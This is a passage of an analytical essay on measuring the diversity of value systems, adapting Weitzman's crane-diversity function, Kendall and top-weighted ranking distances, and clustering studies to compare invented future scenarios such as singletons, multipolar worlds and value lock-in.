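# Measuring diversity among value systems with Weitzman's function and other distance-based measures

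## What a diversity measure for values would have to do

A diversity measure assigns a collection a single number for how much variety it contains. Such measures are mainly used in conservation, where a programme with a limited budget needs some way to tell which losses are worse than others. In *On Diversity* (1992), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how to build a measure from the distance between each pair of objects in a collection. He applied it to species, but the objects could also be value systems. A value system is what an agent or group cares about, described well enough to rank outcomes or to answer questions about what matters.

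Value systems die out too. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in a passage that Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) reprints, describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. One could try to use a diversity measure for values to calculate how much diversity was lost when Catharism disappeared.

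To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose that only four goods matter to anyone: welfare (w), knowledge (k), beauty (b) and growth (g). A value system is then a ranking of the four from best to worst, so a power that holds wkbg ranks welfare first and growth last. The futures built from these rankings are invented examples, not predictions.

### One ruler or several

We need a measure to judge whether a future of competing powers keeps more diversity of values than a future under one agent whose values never change. The literature defines the two futures in ways that make the advantage of competing powers less obvious than it first seems.

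Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a huge variety of agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does now, and a good one might deliberately maintain many different societies as a hedge against going wrong. But he also describes a singleton that forms without conquest because every advanced culture comes to accept the same values, which leaves almost no diversity of values even though the world has no ruler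 in the ordinary sense.

A multipolar future is one in which several independent powers persist and compete. Bostrom uses "multipolar" only in passing, for a world where opposing agencies have significant powers. The definition doesn't require the powers to want different things. Three empires that hold wkbg, wkgb and kwbg make a multipolar world, and they could fight for centuries even though they agree about nearly everything that matters.

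Value lock-in is, roughly, a state in which the values that govern the future can no longer change. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, part of the Better Futures series from the research organisation Forethought, points out that this wording excludes rulers who could change their minds but never will, though they are among the central cases the term should cover. MacAskill prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). By this definition, global value lock-in happens at a time if, before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values, and after it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to leave that subset. This makes lock-in a matter of degree and allows the surviving subset to have more than one member. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its definition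 does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess from a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has already reflected so much that it will probably not change its values.

A singleton with stable values would produce the second future in the question. *What is lock-in* reports that Riedel defined lock-in this way in 2021, for a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Either condition can also occur without the other. MacAskill describes a technological situation in which defending territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If this were true of star systems, whichever groups settled them first could hold them indefinitely, and a multipolar future could be as fixed as any dictatorship, but with several value systems. A world dictator, on the other hand, might cede power or reflect at length and change course, though MacAskill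 thinks extensive reflection is less likely in someone who never has to face an opposing view.

The question therefore mixes two variables, the number of powers and how fixed their values are. A diversity measure instead takes a set of value systems as its input, so someone has to choose which value systems to include. If only the rulers' values count, the set for a singleton with one settled goal has one member, however much its subjects disagree. If the subjects' values also count, a tolerant singleton could easily score higher than the three like-minded empires. The two ways of counting agree in one grim case that MacAskill raises. A regime that designs its citizens could give them preferences that endorse the regime, and rulers and subjects would then share one value system.

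### Five properties with one name

People use the word "diversity" for at least five properties of a set of value systems, and a future can gain one while losing another.

The simplest measure is the number of value systems. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a similar measure when it considers how many powerholders would give the best prospect of a near-best future. Its models point to between 10,000 and 1,000,000, assuming that any two powerholders differ about as much as two randomly selected living humans. Forethought rightly calls this assumption a major limitation. A head count treats ten colleagues as being as diverse as ten strangers, but people who seize power together, such as employees of one AI laboratory, would probably resemble each other far more than strangers do.

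How much the value systems differ from one another is a separate property. One simple way to measure it is to count the pairs of goods that two rankings put in opposite order. By that count, wkbg and wkgb differ by 1, because they disagree only about the order of beauty and growth, while wkbg and gbkw differ by 6, the maximum for four goods. Two powers that hold wkbg and gbkw are therefore much further apart than the three empires, even though there are fewer of them.

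A diversity measure may also need to account for how even the shares are, where a share is the fraction of the population or of resources that a value system governs. A world that splits its resources equally between wkbg and gbkw contains the same value systems as one that splits them 99 to 1, but many people would call the first more diverse. Anyone who mainly fears that value systems will go extinct might not care, so long as the 1 per cent is safe.

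Polarization is the degree to which a population gathers into a few hostile or opposed camps. The equal split between wkbg and gbkw is as polarized as the toy world can get. Suppose a third power holds wgbk, which disagrees with each of the others on three pairs of goods. If it joined them and each power had a third of the resources, there would be more value systems but less polarization.

Finally, a diversity measure should not be expected to assess how good the variety is. The Forethought essay on moral diversity includes "destroyers", actors motivated to destroy a great deal of value. Adding a destroyer to a world of humane powers makes the set of value systems more varied and the world worse. A measure that gave the set a lower score because of that harm would no longer be measuring variety.

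Weitzman's function, which he introduced in 1992, measures the second of these properties, unlikeness. The number of value systems affects the result only through the distances between them, so adding an exact duplicate changes nothing. The function does not use the systems' shares.

The average distance between members, the obvious summary of unlikeness, can rise when a member is lost. For wkbg and gbkw alone, the average is 6. With wgbk added, the three distances are 6, 3 and 3, and the average falls to 4. By that standard, the world would become more diverse if the middle power perished. The average may be sensible to report about a debate, but it is useless to anyone who wants to preserve something. Under Weitzman's function, adding wgbk here increases diversity by 3, its distance from its nearest neighbour. Like Weitzman's function, a measure for comparing what two futures preserve must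 at least never count the loss of a value system as a gain in diversity, and must fall more when a value system with no close relatives is lost than when one of a pair of near-twins is lost.

### The problem of the cranes

Weitzman started from the complaint that everyone in conservation policy wanted to preserve diversity, but hardly anyone could state what quantity they wanted more of. In *What to Preserve*, Weitzman (1993) worked through the problem for the fifteen species of crane that live in the wild. He collected crane experts' rough estimates of each species' chance of going extinct in the wild within 50 years, and took the genetic distances between species from laboratory comparisons of their DNA.

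The distances show a difference between two of the birds that neither extinction risk alone nor a count of species can show. The whooping crane and the Siberian crane were the most endangered, each with a 35 per cent chance of extinction. The whooping crane belongs to a tight cluster of five species, and its nearest relative, the Eurasian crane, is at a distance of 29 and had only a 2 per cent chance of extinction. The Siberian crane's nearest relative is at a distance of 107. If the whooping crane died out, a very similar species would almost certainly remain, whereas the loss of the Siberian crane would take a whole stretch of crane evolution with it.

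Weitzman excluded other reasons for saving a bird from his measure of diversity. He observed that people who cite diversity as grounds for saving the whooping crane often mean that the crane is beautiful, majestic or inspiring. He granted that these are important benefits but left them out, since diversity in his sense is "more a measure of distinctiveness or dissimilarity". A planner can add the direct benefits back afterwards, as Weitzman's later ranking rule for conservation projects does explicitly. According to the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019), the rule multiplies a project's increase in survival probability per dollar spent by a factor that combines a species' distinctiveness, D, with its direct usefulness, U, which includes qualities such as a panda's cuteness.

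Value systems could be scored the same way, with D for unlikeness and U for goodness. This is harder than scoring cranes, because anyone who rates the goodness of value systems already holds one. A holder of wkbg and a holder of gbkw will give quite different U scores. They might still agree on D, which is a practical reason to calculate it separately, but they may also dispute which disagreements between value systems are large.

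### What counts as a distance

A distance is a function d that gives every pair of items a number, with three properties. The number is never negative. It is zero when the two items are identical. And it is the same in both directions, so that d(x, y) = d(y, x). Many distances also satisfy the triangle inequality:

$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

On a map, this means that going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly. For value systems, it means that if x nearly agrees with y, and y nearly agrees with z, then x and z cannot differ greatly. The three empires meet this condition, since wkgb and kwbg each differ from wkbg by 1 and differ from each other by 2.

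Measured distances can violate the triangle inequality. In Weitzman's crane data, the Eurasian crane is 7 from the hooded crane and 29 from the whooping crane, so the hooded and whooping cranes should be at most 36 apart, but their distance in the table is 43. The units are hundredths of a degree in the temperature at which the strands of hybrid DNA separate, and individual trials carry considerable experimental error, so noise is a likely cause. Weitzman applied his function to the table anyway. Distances between value systems estimated from interviews or texts could also violate the inequality, and the cause might be more fundamental than noise, for instance if respondents have different issues in mind when they compare different pairs.

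The bigger worry is that values have no equivalent of DNA. Weitzman challenged critics of his genetic distances to propose better ones, arguing that if you cannot say how different two species are, you have almost no hope of saying how diverse a whole collection is. The same logic applies to values, but the challenge is less persuasive there. Weitzman could point to more than 1,100 laboratory comparisons behind his table, and a critic who suspects that no single number captures the difference between two moralities does not have to supply one, because that burden falls on whoever wants the measure.

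### From value systems to a comparison

The procedure has five steps. The first is to choose what counts as one unit, such as a person, a people, a doctrine or a civilization. Weitzman left this choice open even for wildlife, where the unit could be an individual, a species, a community or an ecosystem, and worked with species. The second step is to assign a distance to every pair of units. The third is to combine the distances into one number for any set of units that might survive, which Weitzman's function does by a recursion that removes one member at a time. The fourth is to estimate the probability of each surviving set and use these probabilities to calculate a weighted average of the diversity numbers. Fifteen crane species already have 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns of survival and extinction. The last step is to decide how much weight to give this average relative to everything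 else one wants from the future. Two futures can be compared only if the same units and the same distance scale are used for both.

Each of these steps can be done in more than one way, and the combining step has well-developed alternatives. Mulier, Courtois and Figuières (2015), in *A Tale of Two Diversities*, stress that biodiversity has several indices and compare Weitzman's with one that ecologists took from the statistician C. R. Rao. The economists Nehring and Puppe (2003) base the diversity of a set on the number and weight of the different attributes, or features, that its members have. They treat Weitzman's model as the special case in which the attributes form a hierarchy, like the branches of a family tree.

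Ammann and Puppe (2025) apply that attribute approach to sets of preferences, which are much closer to value systems than cranes are, though still very different from civilizations. Weitzman expected many of his themes to hold at other levels of analysis, but in 1993 he had worked out a numerical example only for species. The Forethought essay on moral diversity is about the long-run future, but it holds the typical difference between powerholders fixed and varies only their number. A distance-based measure would let that difference vary too, so a coup by one laboratory's staff and a coup by the same number of strangers would no longer count as equally diverse.

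## Deciding what counts as one value system and which differences matter

Calculating a distance between value systems requires first deciding what counts as one value system and which disagreements count as differences. Neither decision is mathematical, and either can change which of two futures ranks as more diverse.

The number of value systems destroyed by the crusade against the Cathars depends on what counts as one. If the unit is a religion, the crusade destroyed none, because Christianity survived. If the unit is a sect, it destroyed one, and if the unit is a person, it destroyed about 200,000. Weitzman could leave the unit undefined for wildlife because ornithologists already accepted a list of crane species, but nobody has a comparable list of value systems.

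### Splitting and merging

Suppose a world contains two doctrines, wkbg and gbkw, which disagree about all six pairs of goods. Weitzman's function values this set at 6 above the base value, which is its value for any set with one member. An observer then finds that the followers of wkbg are divided into three sects. One holds wkbg, another swaps the last two goods (wkgb), and the third swaps the first two (kwbg). The number of value systems doubles from two to four, but Weitzman's function rises only from 6 to 8 above the base value, because each new ranking differs from wkbg on only one pair.

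So the function dampens the effect of splitting, which is an advantage over a head count, but small additions still accumulate. Suppose distances could take fractional values, and a million followers of one doctrine were each at least 0.00001 from every other. Together they would contribute at least about 10, which is more than the distance between exact opposites. An analyst who counts people and one who counts doctrines could therefore disagree about where most of the world's diversity lies.

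Merging value systems can distort the measurement more. If three peoples hold the rankings wkbg, gbkw and wgbk, they score 9 above the base value as separate units. A historian who treats them as one civilization needs a single ranking, and a majority vote on each pair of goods gives wgbk. The set then has one member and scores only the base value, although no people's ranking has changed. Merging also hides later losses, because the historian's set would still have one member if the people that holds wkbg died out.

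Treating value systems within a threshold distance of each other as one unit doesn't always work, because there can be more than one way to group them. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, give an abstract example. If x is similar to y, and y to z, but x is not similar to z, there are two ways to sort the three into the fewest possible groups of similar items. The same is true of the three like-minded empires from earlier. With a threshold of 1, wkbg can join either wkgb or kwbg, but wkgb and kwbg are 2 apart and cannot share a group. Both groupings have two units, but if the empire that holds kwbg falls, a whole unit is lost if kwbg was on its own, and only half of one if it was grouped with wkbg.

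Livestock geneticists make a similar criticism of Weitzman's method. When they apply it to breeds of cattle or pigs, each breed is a single point, so the method ignores variation within breeds. It can even favour inbreeding, because a small, isolated herd grows genetically more distant from other breeds while losing its own variety, and the method counts only the distance. In the same way, a small, strictly disciplined sect could score higher than a large church whose members disagree widely. Weitzman wrote that variation within species could in principle be included without difficulty if someone had measured it, and social scientists have measured some of the variation within value systems.

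### How much variation lies between peoples

Peoples seem like natural units because they have names and histories, and we can recognise when they die out. In *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (2017), Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg tested how well ethnic groups correspond to differences in norms, values and attitudes in 76 countries. They used data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart between 1981 and 2008. For each question, they calculated the probability that two randomly chosen residents of a country would give different answers, and then how much of that disagreement remained, on average, when both residents came from the same ethnic group. The 2015 working version describes the design in detail.

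The summary *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016) reports that only 1.2 per cent of the variation in survey answers lay between ethnic groups, with the rest within them. The share between countries was higher, at 7.4 per cent, but more than nine tenths of the variation still lay within countries. The share between ethnic groups depended little on the choice of questions, staying between 1 and 1.7 per cent across the survey's topic categories.

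Desmet and colleagues found that ethnicity statistically significantly predicted answers to 43 per cent of questions in the average country, but adding it to age, sex, education and income raised the share of variation explained only from 2.7 to 4.1 per cent. They also found that civil conflict was more likely where ethnic and cultural differences coincided more. A small difference between groups can therefore matter a great deal to politics even if it explains little of the variety in people's answers.

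The 1.2 per cent figure may understate the differences between peoples. Any two different answers count as equally different, whether they are next to each other on a ten-point scale or at opposite ends, although the results were similar when the economists used only questions with two possible answers. Respondents who answer carelessly, or who would answer differently next week, also add to the measured variation within a group. And because the figure is an average over separate questions, it can miss patterns that appear only when many answers are considered together.

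A made-up example shows how large the last effect could be. Suppose there are two equally large populations, and 55 per cent of one and 45 per cent of the other answer yes to each of 300 questions. Only 1 per cent of the variation on any single question lies between the populations. But members of the first average 165 yes answers, and members of the second average 135. If answers to different questions were independent, someone who saw only a respondent's total could guess which population the respondent came from correctly about 96 per cent of the time. Real answers are correlated, so the guesses would be less accurate in practice.

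This doesn't justify treating each people as a unit, though, because a diversity measure depends on distances, not on how easily respondents can be sorted into peoples. In the same example, two members of the same people disagree on 49.5 per cent of questions, and two members of different peoples disagree on 50.5 per cent. Representing each people by its average answers discards almost all the recorded disagreement.

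Counting persons instead of peoples is awkward for long-run comparisons, because everyone in the survey will die and what might last is whatever they pass on through a church, a school, a constitution or a family. We can't tell from the survey how much of the variation within peoples could last in this way and how much is temperament or mood. A unit for comparing futures should be able to persist or disappear as a whole. Doctrines and traditions meet this requirement better than peoples or persons do, but using them requires finding out who holds which doctrine.

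### Value systems found by clustering

One way to identify value systems is to group people by the choices they make. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, did this with data on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had stated a preference between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They represented a value system as three weights, one for each value, that add up to 1. Their algorithm begins with several guesses at the weights, assigns each traveller to the set that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit its travellers better, and repeats. It occasionally makes random changes to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

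A single value system for everyone matched 80.7 per cent of choices, two matched 81.5 per cent and three matched 84.5 per cent. With three, about 262 travellers fell into a group that cared almost only about comfort, 88 into one that cared mostly about time, and 38 into one that cared mostly about cost. The groups were well separated, since even the two most similar value systems disagreed on about 43 per cent of the choices.

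But the number of value systems depended on a maximum that the researchers set. They varied it from 2 to 12, and the algorithm always used as many groups as they allowed. They attribute this to a known limitation of the method, which favours a close fit to each traveller over clear separation between groups. Their score for balancing the two goals was highest with two groups, yet they preferred three because the improvement in fit was more noticeable. Someone else could conclude from a gain of less than four percentage points that the travellers share one value system and choose a little erratically. Clustering makes the choice of unit explicit and repeatable, but a person still has to set the maximum number of groups and the trade-off between fit and separation.

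The groups might not reflect values at all. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time-saving group as in the whole sample. Employers probably paid the fare for many of them, in which case membership in the group shows who was paying and little about what the members care about.

The analysis also depends on how the researchers defined each value. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and less time between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where a route was better on only one, they left the model free to predict anything. When they fitted a single value system, it put almost all its weight on comfort, and they suggest this freedom may be the reason. The model reproduced their definitions perfectly, but that doesn't show that the travellers would have accepted them.

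The later paper *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from single choices to sequences of decisions. It allows that people may disagree about what a value means, but assumes a near-consensus within a society and mentions medicine as a field that has one. This assumption is reasonable for train journeys, but much less so for two civilizations that both prize "freedom" and mean different things by it. An analyst who made it there would miss some of the diversity.

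### Why counting shared features fails

These judgements can't be avoided by counting every feature that two value systems share and treating the count as their similarity. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe derived the ugly duckling theorem, which implies that any two different value systems share the same number of features if every possible feature is counted. The name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

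The smallest interesting case has three doctrines. A feature either applies or doesn't apply to each of them, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns, and features with the same pattern count as one. For wkbg, wkgb and gbkw, it is easy to find an ordinary description for every pattern:

| Feature | wkbg | wkgb | gbkw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks knowledge first | no | no | no |
| Ranks growth last | yes | no | no |
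| Ranks beauty last | no | yes | no |
| Ranks growth first | no | no | yes |
| Ranks welfare first | yes | yes | no |
| Does not rank beauty last | yes | no | yes |
| Ranks growth above beauty | no | yes | yes |
| Ranks all four goods | yes | yes | yes |

The near-twins wkbg and wkgb share exactly two features: both rank welfare first, and both rank all four goods. The exact opposites wkbg and gbkw also share exactly two, since neither ranks beauty last and both rank all four goods. The remaining pair shares two as well. The same thing happens with any number of doctrines. If there are n of them, there are 2ⁿ patterns. A pattern that applies to both members of a given pair can still apply or not apply to each of the other n − 2 doctrines, so every pair shares

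$$2^{n-2}$$

features, however alike or unlike its members seem.

"Does not rank beauty last" is the negation of "ranks beauty last", so anyone who counts only one of them as a feature needs a reason. The theorem shows that similarity has to come from a decision to count some features and ignore others, or to give them different weights. This doesn't make all similarity an illusion. Counting the pairs of goods that two rankings put in opposite order is one such decision. It uses six features, one for each pair of goods, weights them equally and ignores everything else.

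The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count for three objects in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), as part of a broader attack on the idea of similarity. He argued that calling two things similar says very little until someone specifies in what respect, and that the word "similar" is often superfluous after that. In his example of airport luggage, which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, a pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about where they are going and who owns them.

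If Goodman is right, a distance between value systems can't be independent evidence of how different they are, because it summarises a list of features that someone has already chosen and weighted. The summary can still be useful, since nobody can keep hundreds of features for dozens of doctrines in mind, but people who disagree about the list will also disagree about the distance.

Even in biology, how similar two species are depends on which features count. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, give the example of whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. If only biological classification counts, whales belong with rhinos, because both are mammals. If living in the ocean also counts, whales share something with sharks too and fall between the other two. Biologists can at least defend using only classification by appeal to common descent. Nehring and Puppe also cite Stefan Baumgärtner's argument that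 measuring diversity always presupposes some value judgement.

For value systems, the choice of features can reverse a comparison. Suppose one future preserves wkbg and wgbk, and another preserves wkbg and kwbg. If all six pairs of goods count equally, the rankings are 3 apart in the first future and 1 apart in the second, so the first is more diverse. If only the top-ranked good counts, with a distance of 1 when the top goods differ and 0 when they match, the second future is more diverse, because wkbg and wgbk both put welfare first and are therefore 0 apart. Counting all the pairs makes sense for a civilization that has to trade all four goods off against each other, and counting only the top good makes sense for one that puts nearly all its resources into its highest priority.

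Bossert and colleagues suggest that similarity, in the applications they discuss, depends on "objective judgment or social norms" rather than individual opinion. To compare two political parties, for instance, one can look at their differences on important issues such as tax, education, the environment and defence. This works fairly well within one country, where voters broadly agree on which issues are important. But social norms are part of what a diversity measure for values is supposed to compare. If we use one society's norms to choose the important issues, we measure all other value systems by that society's values.

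### Same verdicts, different reasons

Two doctrines could both hold wkbg, one putting welfare first because God commands it and the other because suffering is bad in itself. They would rank every outcome the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues would treat them as equivalent, since their method compares value systems only by the preferences they produce.

It is sensible by default to count two doctrines as one value system if they would always lead to the same choices. Unlike choices, reasons often can't be observed, and people are unreliable when they report their own. If the point of preserving a value system is to affect what happens, a second doctrine that would always lead to the same choices adds nothing.

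Two doctrines may agree about every case considered so far and still disagree about the next one, so past agreement does not show that they always agree. Suppose both call for protecting an ancient forest, one because the forest is part of God's creation and the other because people enjoy walking in it. They will disagree once someone offers to replace the forest with a park that people would enjoy more. A comparison based on past choices would have put the distance between them at zero, and an analyst who relied on it would have considered one of them expendable.

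Much of the disagreement about reasons therefore becomes disagreement about verdicts if the comparison includes enough hypothetical cases. This suggests comparing doctrines over the widest range of outcomes on which one can get answers, including strange ones. Nine choices between train routes, for example, are far too few to distinguish a traveller who is thrifty on principle from one who is short of money.

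Two doctrines, one religious and one secular, could agree about every possible outcome today but change in response to different arguments or evidence. A new reading of scripture might change only the religious doctrine, while a discovery about animal pain might change only the secular one. If values can still be revised, this is a good reason to count the doctrines separately, because they may diverge later. If values are locked in, the remaining reason is the view that variety of thought is worth having for its own sake, even when it makes no difference to what anyone does.

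Someone who holds that view can add a term r to the distance between any two doctrines with different kinds of justification. If r is 2, the religious and secular versions of wkbg are further apart than secular wkbg and secular wkgb, which disagree about an actual trade-off. If r is 0.1, the difference in reasons is little more than a tie-breaker. We can't determine the right value by observation, because r expresses how much the person who chooses it cares about reasons.

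### Same ends, different beliefs

The opposite problem arises when groups want the same things but disagree about the facts. Suppose two peoples both hold wkbg, but one believes that economic growth makes people better off and the other believes that it ruins their health and their communities. They will disagree on almost every question of economic policy, so a questionnaire about policy would place them far apart. The same questionnaire could also miss a real difference in values, because a people that puts welfare first and believes growth improves it may vote exactly like a people that values growth for its own sake.

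Existing surveys mix the two kinds of disagreement. As a check on their main results, Desmet and colleagues repeated the analysis with nine questions that economists often use to study culture. Some concern values, such as whether children should learn obedience or thrift, but others concern beliefs, such as whether most people can be trusted or whether hell exists. Two people could disagree about trust just because they live in different neighbourhoods. The mixture is harmless when studying culture broadly, but it is a problem when measuring how much two groups' ends differ.

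A possible solution is to ask what each group would want if certain facts were settled. For example, two peoples who disagree about economic growth could be asked whether they would want more of it if it did make people healthier and happier. If both say yes, their disagreement is about economics. Evidence could in principle resolve it without either people giving up anything it values, so it seems wrong to count that as a loss of diversity of values.

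The solution works less well for religious and metaphysical beliefs. According to the usual account, the Cathars believed that an evil power had made the material world, and their most devout members renounced meat and sex for that reason. We can compare what the Cathars would have wanted if the Catholic account of creation were true with what Innocent III would have wanted if the Cathar account were. Perhaps both would have said that they wanted to serve the good God and save souls. By this test, the two sides had nearly the same values, and the destruction of Catharism hardly reduced the diversity of values.

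Few people would accept that conclusion, and there are two ways to avoid it. We could count beliefs that organise a whole way of life as part of the value system, even though they are claims about what is true. This would make the boundary vague, since trust in markets or in science can organise a life too. Or we could measure ends and beliefs separately, and say that the crusade destroyed mainly diversity of belief. The second option seems better for comparing futures. Beliefs can respond to evidence in a way that ends may not, so much of the diversity of belief in a future might disappear because people learned the truth. With a combined number, we could not tell that loss from one caused by conquest.

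### Whether critics owe a better distance

Weitzman wrote that he used genetic distances between cranes primarily because someone had measured them, and only secondarily because they might be conceptually better. Physical or behavioural differences would also do if someone could quantify them. The challenge to critics to propose a better distance therefore did not assume that DNA captures everything important about a crane.

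The challenge is fair to a critic who refuses to make any comparison. Anyone who thinks that losing the last holders of gbkw would be worse than losing one of the three like-minded empires already has some idea of the distance between value systems, and we can reasonably ask them to state it.

Weitzman's challenge is much weaker against a critic who does propose a distance. He could expect most reasonable proposals for cranes to roughly agree, since, as he noted, genetic and physical comparisons typically agree well when biologists use them to reconstruct family trees. For value systems, there are too many candidate distances, and they are not all estimates of one common history. A holder of wkbg may propose weighting disagreements about welfare most heavily, and a holder of gbkw may propose the same for growth. Each can claim to have met Weitzman's challenge, and there is no equivalent of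 a better laboratory method to decide between them. Choosing one of their distances means taking a side in the disagreement that the measure was supposed to describe.

The best available response is to calculate diversity with several defensible distances and trust only the comparisons that hold under all of them. For example, a future that preserves wkbg and gbkw is at least as diverse as one that preserves wkbg and kwbg, whether we count differences in the order of all pairs of goods (6 against 1) or only in the top good (1 against 1). The earlier comparison, of {wkbg, wgbk} with {wkbg, kwbg}, reverses when the rule changes, so it can't be settled without a reason to prefer one rule over the other.

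## Calculating distances from rankings and utility functions

Rankings contain just enough information to calculate a distance between two value systems. A ranking shows which of any two goods ranks higher in a value system, so two rankings can be compared by checking whether they agree on each pair. A utility function also shows by how much, but comparing utility functions requires a common scale.

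### Counting reversed pairs

The distance in the examples so far, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, is the Kendall distance. Hashemi and Endriss, in *Measuring Diversity of Preferences in a Group* (2014), write a ranking R as the set of all ordered pairs (x, y) in which x stands above y. They define the distance as

$$K(R,R') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|R \setminus R'| + |R' \setminus R|\right)$$

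where R \ R′ contains the pairs that are in R but not in R′. Each disagreement adds one pair to R \ R′ and one to R′ \ R, so half the total is the number of disagreements. The triangle inequality always holds. If x and z disagree about a pair of goods, then y has to disagree with one of them about it, so the distance from x to z can't exceed the distance through y.

The examples here are four invented futures. In the competitive future, rivalry has eliminated every power that doesn't put growth first, and the three survivors hold gwkb, gkwb and gwbk. In the two-bloc future, one bloc holds wkbg and the other holds its reverse, gbkw. In the four-way future, four civilizations hold wkbg, kbgw, bgwk and gwkb, a cycle in which moving the top good to the bottom gives the next ranking. In the locked-in future, wkbg governs everything and nobody can change it.

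Take gkwb and gwbk from the competitive future. Both put growth first, so they agree on the three pairs that include growth. Both also put welfare above beauty. They disagree about knowledge and welfare, and about knowledge and beauty, so their distance is 2. The same count for every pair gives these tables:

| Competitive | gwkb | gkwb | gwbk |
|---|---|---|---|
| gwkb | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| gkwb | 1 | 0 | 2 |
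| gwbk | 1 | 2 | 0 |

| Two-bloc | wkbg | gbkw |
|---|---|---|
| wkbg | 0 | 6 |
| gbkw | 6 | 0 |

| Four-way | wkbg | kbgw | bgwk | gwkb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wkbg | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| kbgw | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| bgwk | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| gwkb | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The locked-in future has one value system, so its only distance is zero. In the competitive future, the powers agree about growth and can disagree about only three pairs of goods. No two of them could be more than 3 apart, however many survived. In the four-way future, 3 is the smallest distance between any two civilizations. Combining each table into one diversity score is a separate step.

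Other formulas give different distance tables. Hashemi and Endriss also list Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each good moves between two rankings. The footrule distance from wkbg to its reverse, gbkw, is 8, and so is the distance from wkbg to bgwk. The Kendall distances are 6 and 4, respectively. The footrule therefore puts opposite members of the four-way cycle as far apart as the two hostile blocs, even though opposite members of the cycle agree on the order of two pairs of goods.

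### What the count leaves out

The Kendall distance doesn't reflect how strongly anyone prefers one good to another. Suppose two peoples both hold wkbg, but one thinks a world devoted to knowledge would be nearly as good as one devoted to welfare, and the other thinks it would be nearly as bad as one devoted to growth. Given a choice between a world of knowledge for certain and a coin toss between welfare and growth, the first people would choose knowledge and the second would toss the coin, yet the distance between them is zero. Conversely, wkbg and kwbg are 1 apart even if both sides think the choice between welfare and knowledge hardly matters.

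A swap at the top also counts the same as a swap at the bottom. Both kwbg and wkgb are at distance 1 from wkbg, but only kwbg has a different first priority. Karpov (2016) argues in *Preference diversity orderings* that in many decisions, differences near the top of people's rankings cause more disagreement than differences near the bottom. He gives each position a score and compares the scores an alternative receives from different people.

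The same ingredients make a top-weighted distance. Give the four positions scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0, add up the absolute differences between the scores that two rankings give each good, and halve the total:

$$d_{top}(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}|s_x(a) - s_y(a)|$$

Swapping the top two goods then gives a distance of 3, swapping the middle two gives 2, and swapping the bottom two gives 1. The example changes as follows:

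| Future | Kendall distances (maximum 6) | Top-weighted distances (maximum 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Two-bloc | 6 | 8 |
| Four-way, neighbours in the cycle | 3 | 6 |
| Four-way, opposites in the cycle | 4 | 8 |

The four-way future gains the most because each of its civilizations has a different first priority. Opposites in the cycle are now as far apart as the two blocs, which was also true under the footrule.

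The scores are a choice, and small changes to them can change which set is more diverse. Earlier, {wkbg, wgbk} was more diverse than {wkbg, kwbg} when all pairs of goods counted, but less diverse when only the top good counted. With scores of 6, 3, 1 and 0, the two sets tie at a distance of 3 each. Raising the top score above 6 makes {wkbg, kwbg} more diverse, and lowering it makes {wkbg, wgbk} more diverse.

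One can also argue against giving the top of a ranking more weight. Karpov discusses a symmetry condition under which reversing every ranking leaves diversity unchanged, since some voting methods give the bottom of a ranking as much importance as the top. A people with a powerful enemy may care more about avoiding its worst outcome than about reaching its best.

The Kendall distance also depends on the list of goods. Suppose an analyst splits welfare into human welfare and animal welfare, and every value system ranks the two next to each other, in the same order, in welfare's place. The distance between wkbg and kwbg rises from 1 to 2, because the two rankings now disagree on two pairs of goods instead of one. The distance between wkbg and wkgb remains 1. If the analyst splits welfare into three, the distance between wkbg and kwbg becomes 3. It now exceeds the distance between wkbg and wbgk,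 which is still 2, although it was smaller before the split and nobody's values have changed. Dividing every distance by the number of pairs on the list doesn't help, since it shrinks all the distances by the same factor.

Removing a good can make two value systems identical. Without growth, wkbg and gwkb both become wkb, so the four-way future has only three value systems, each at distance 2 from the others. The distance between the two blocs falls from 6 to 3. The competitive future's distances are still 1, 1 and 2, because its powers agreed about growth. An analyst who had never thought of growth as something to value for its own sake would therefore calculate the correct distances for the competitive future but get those for the other two futures badly wrong.

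### Why raw utilities can't be compared

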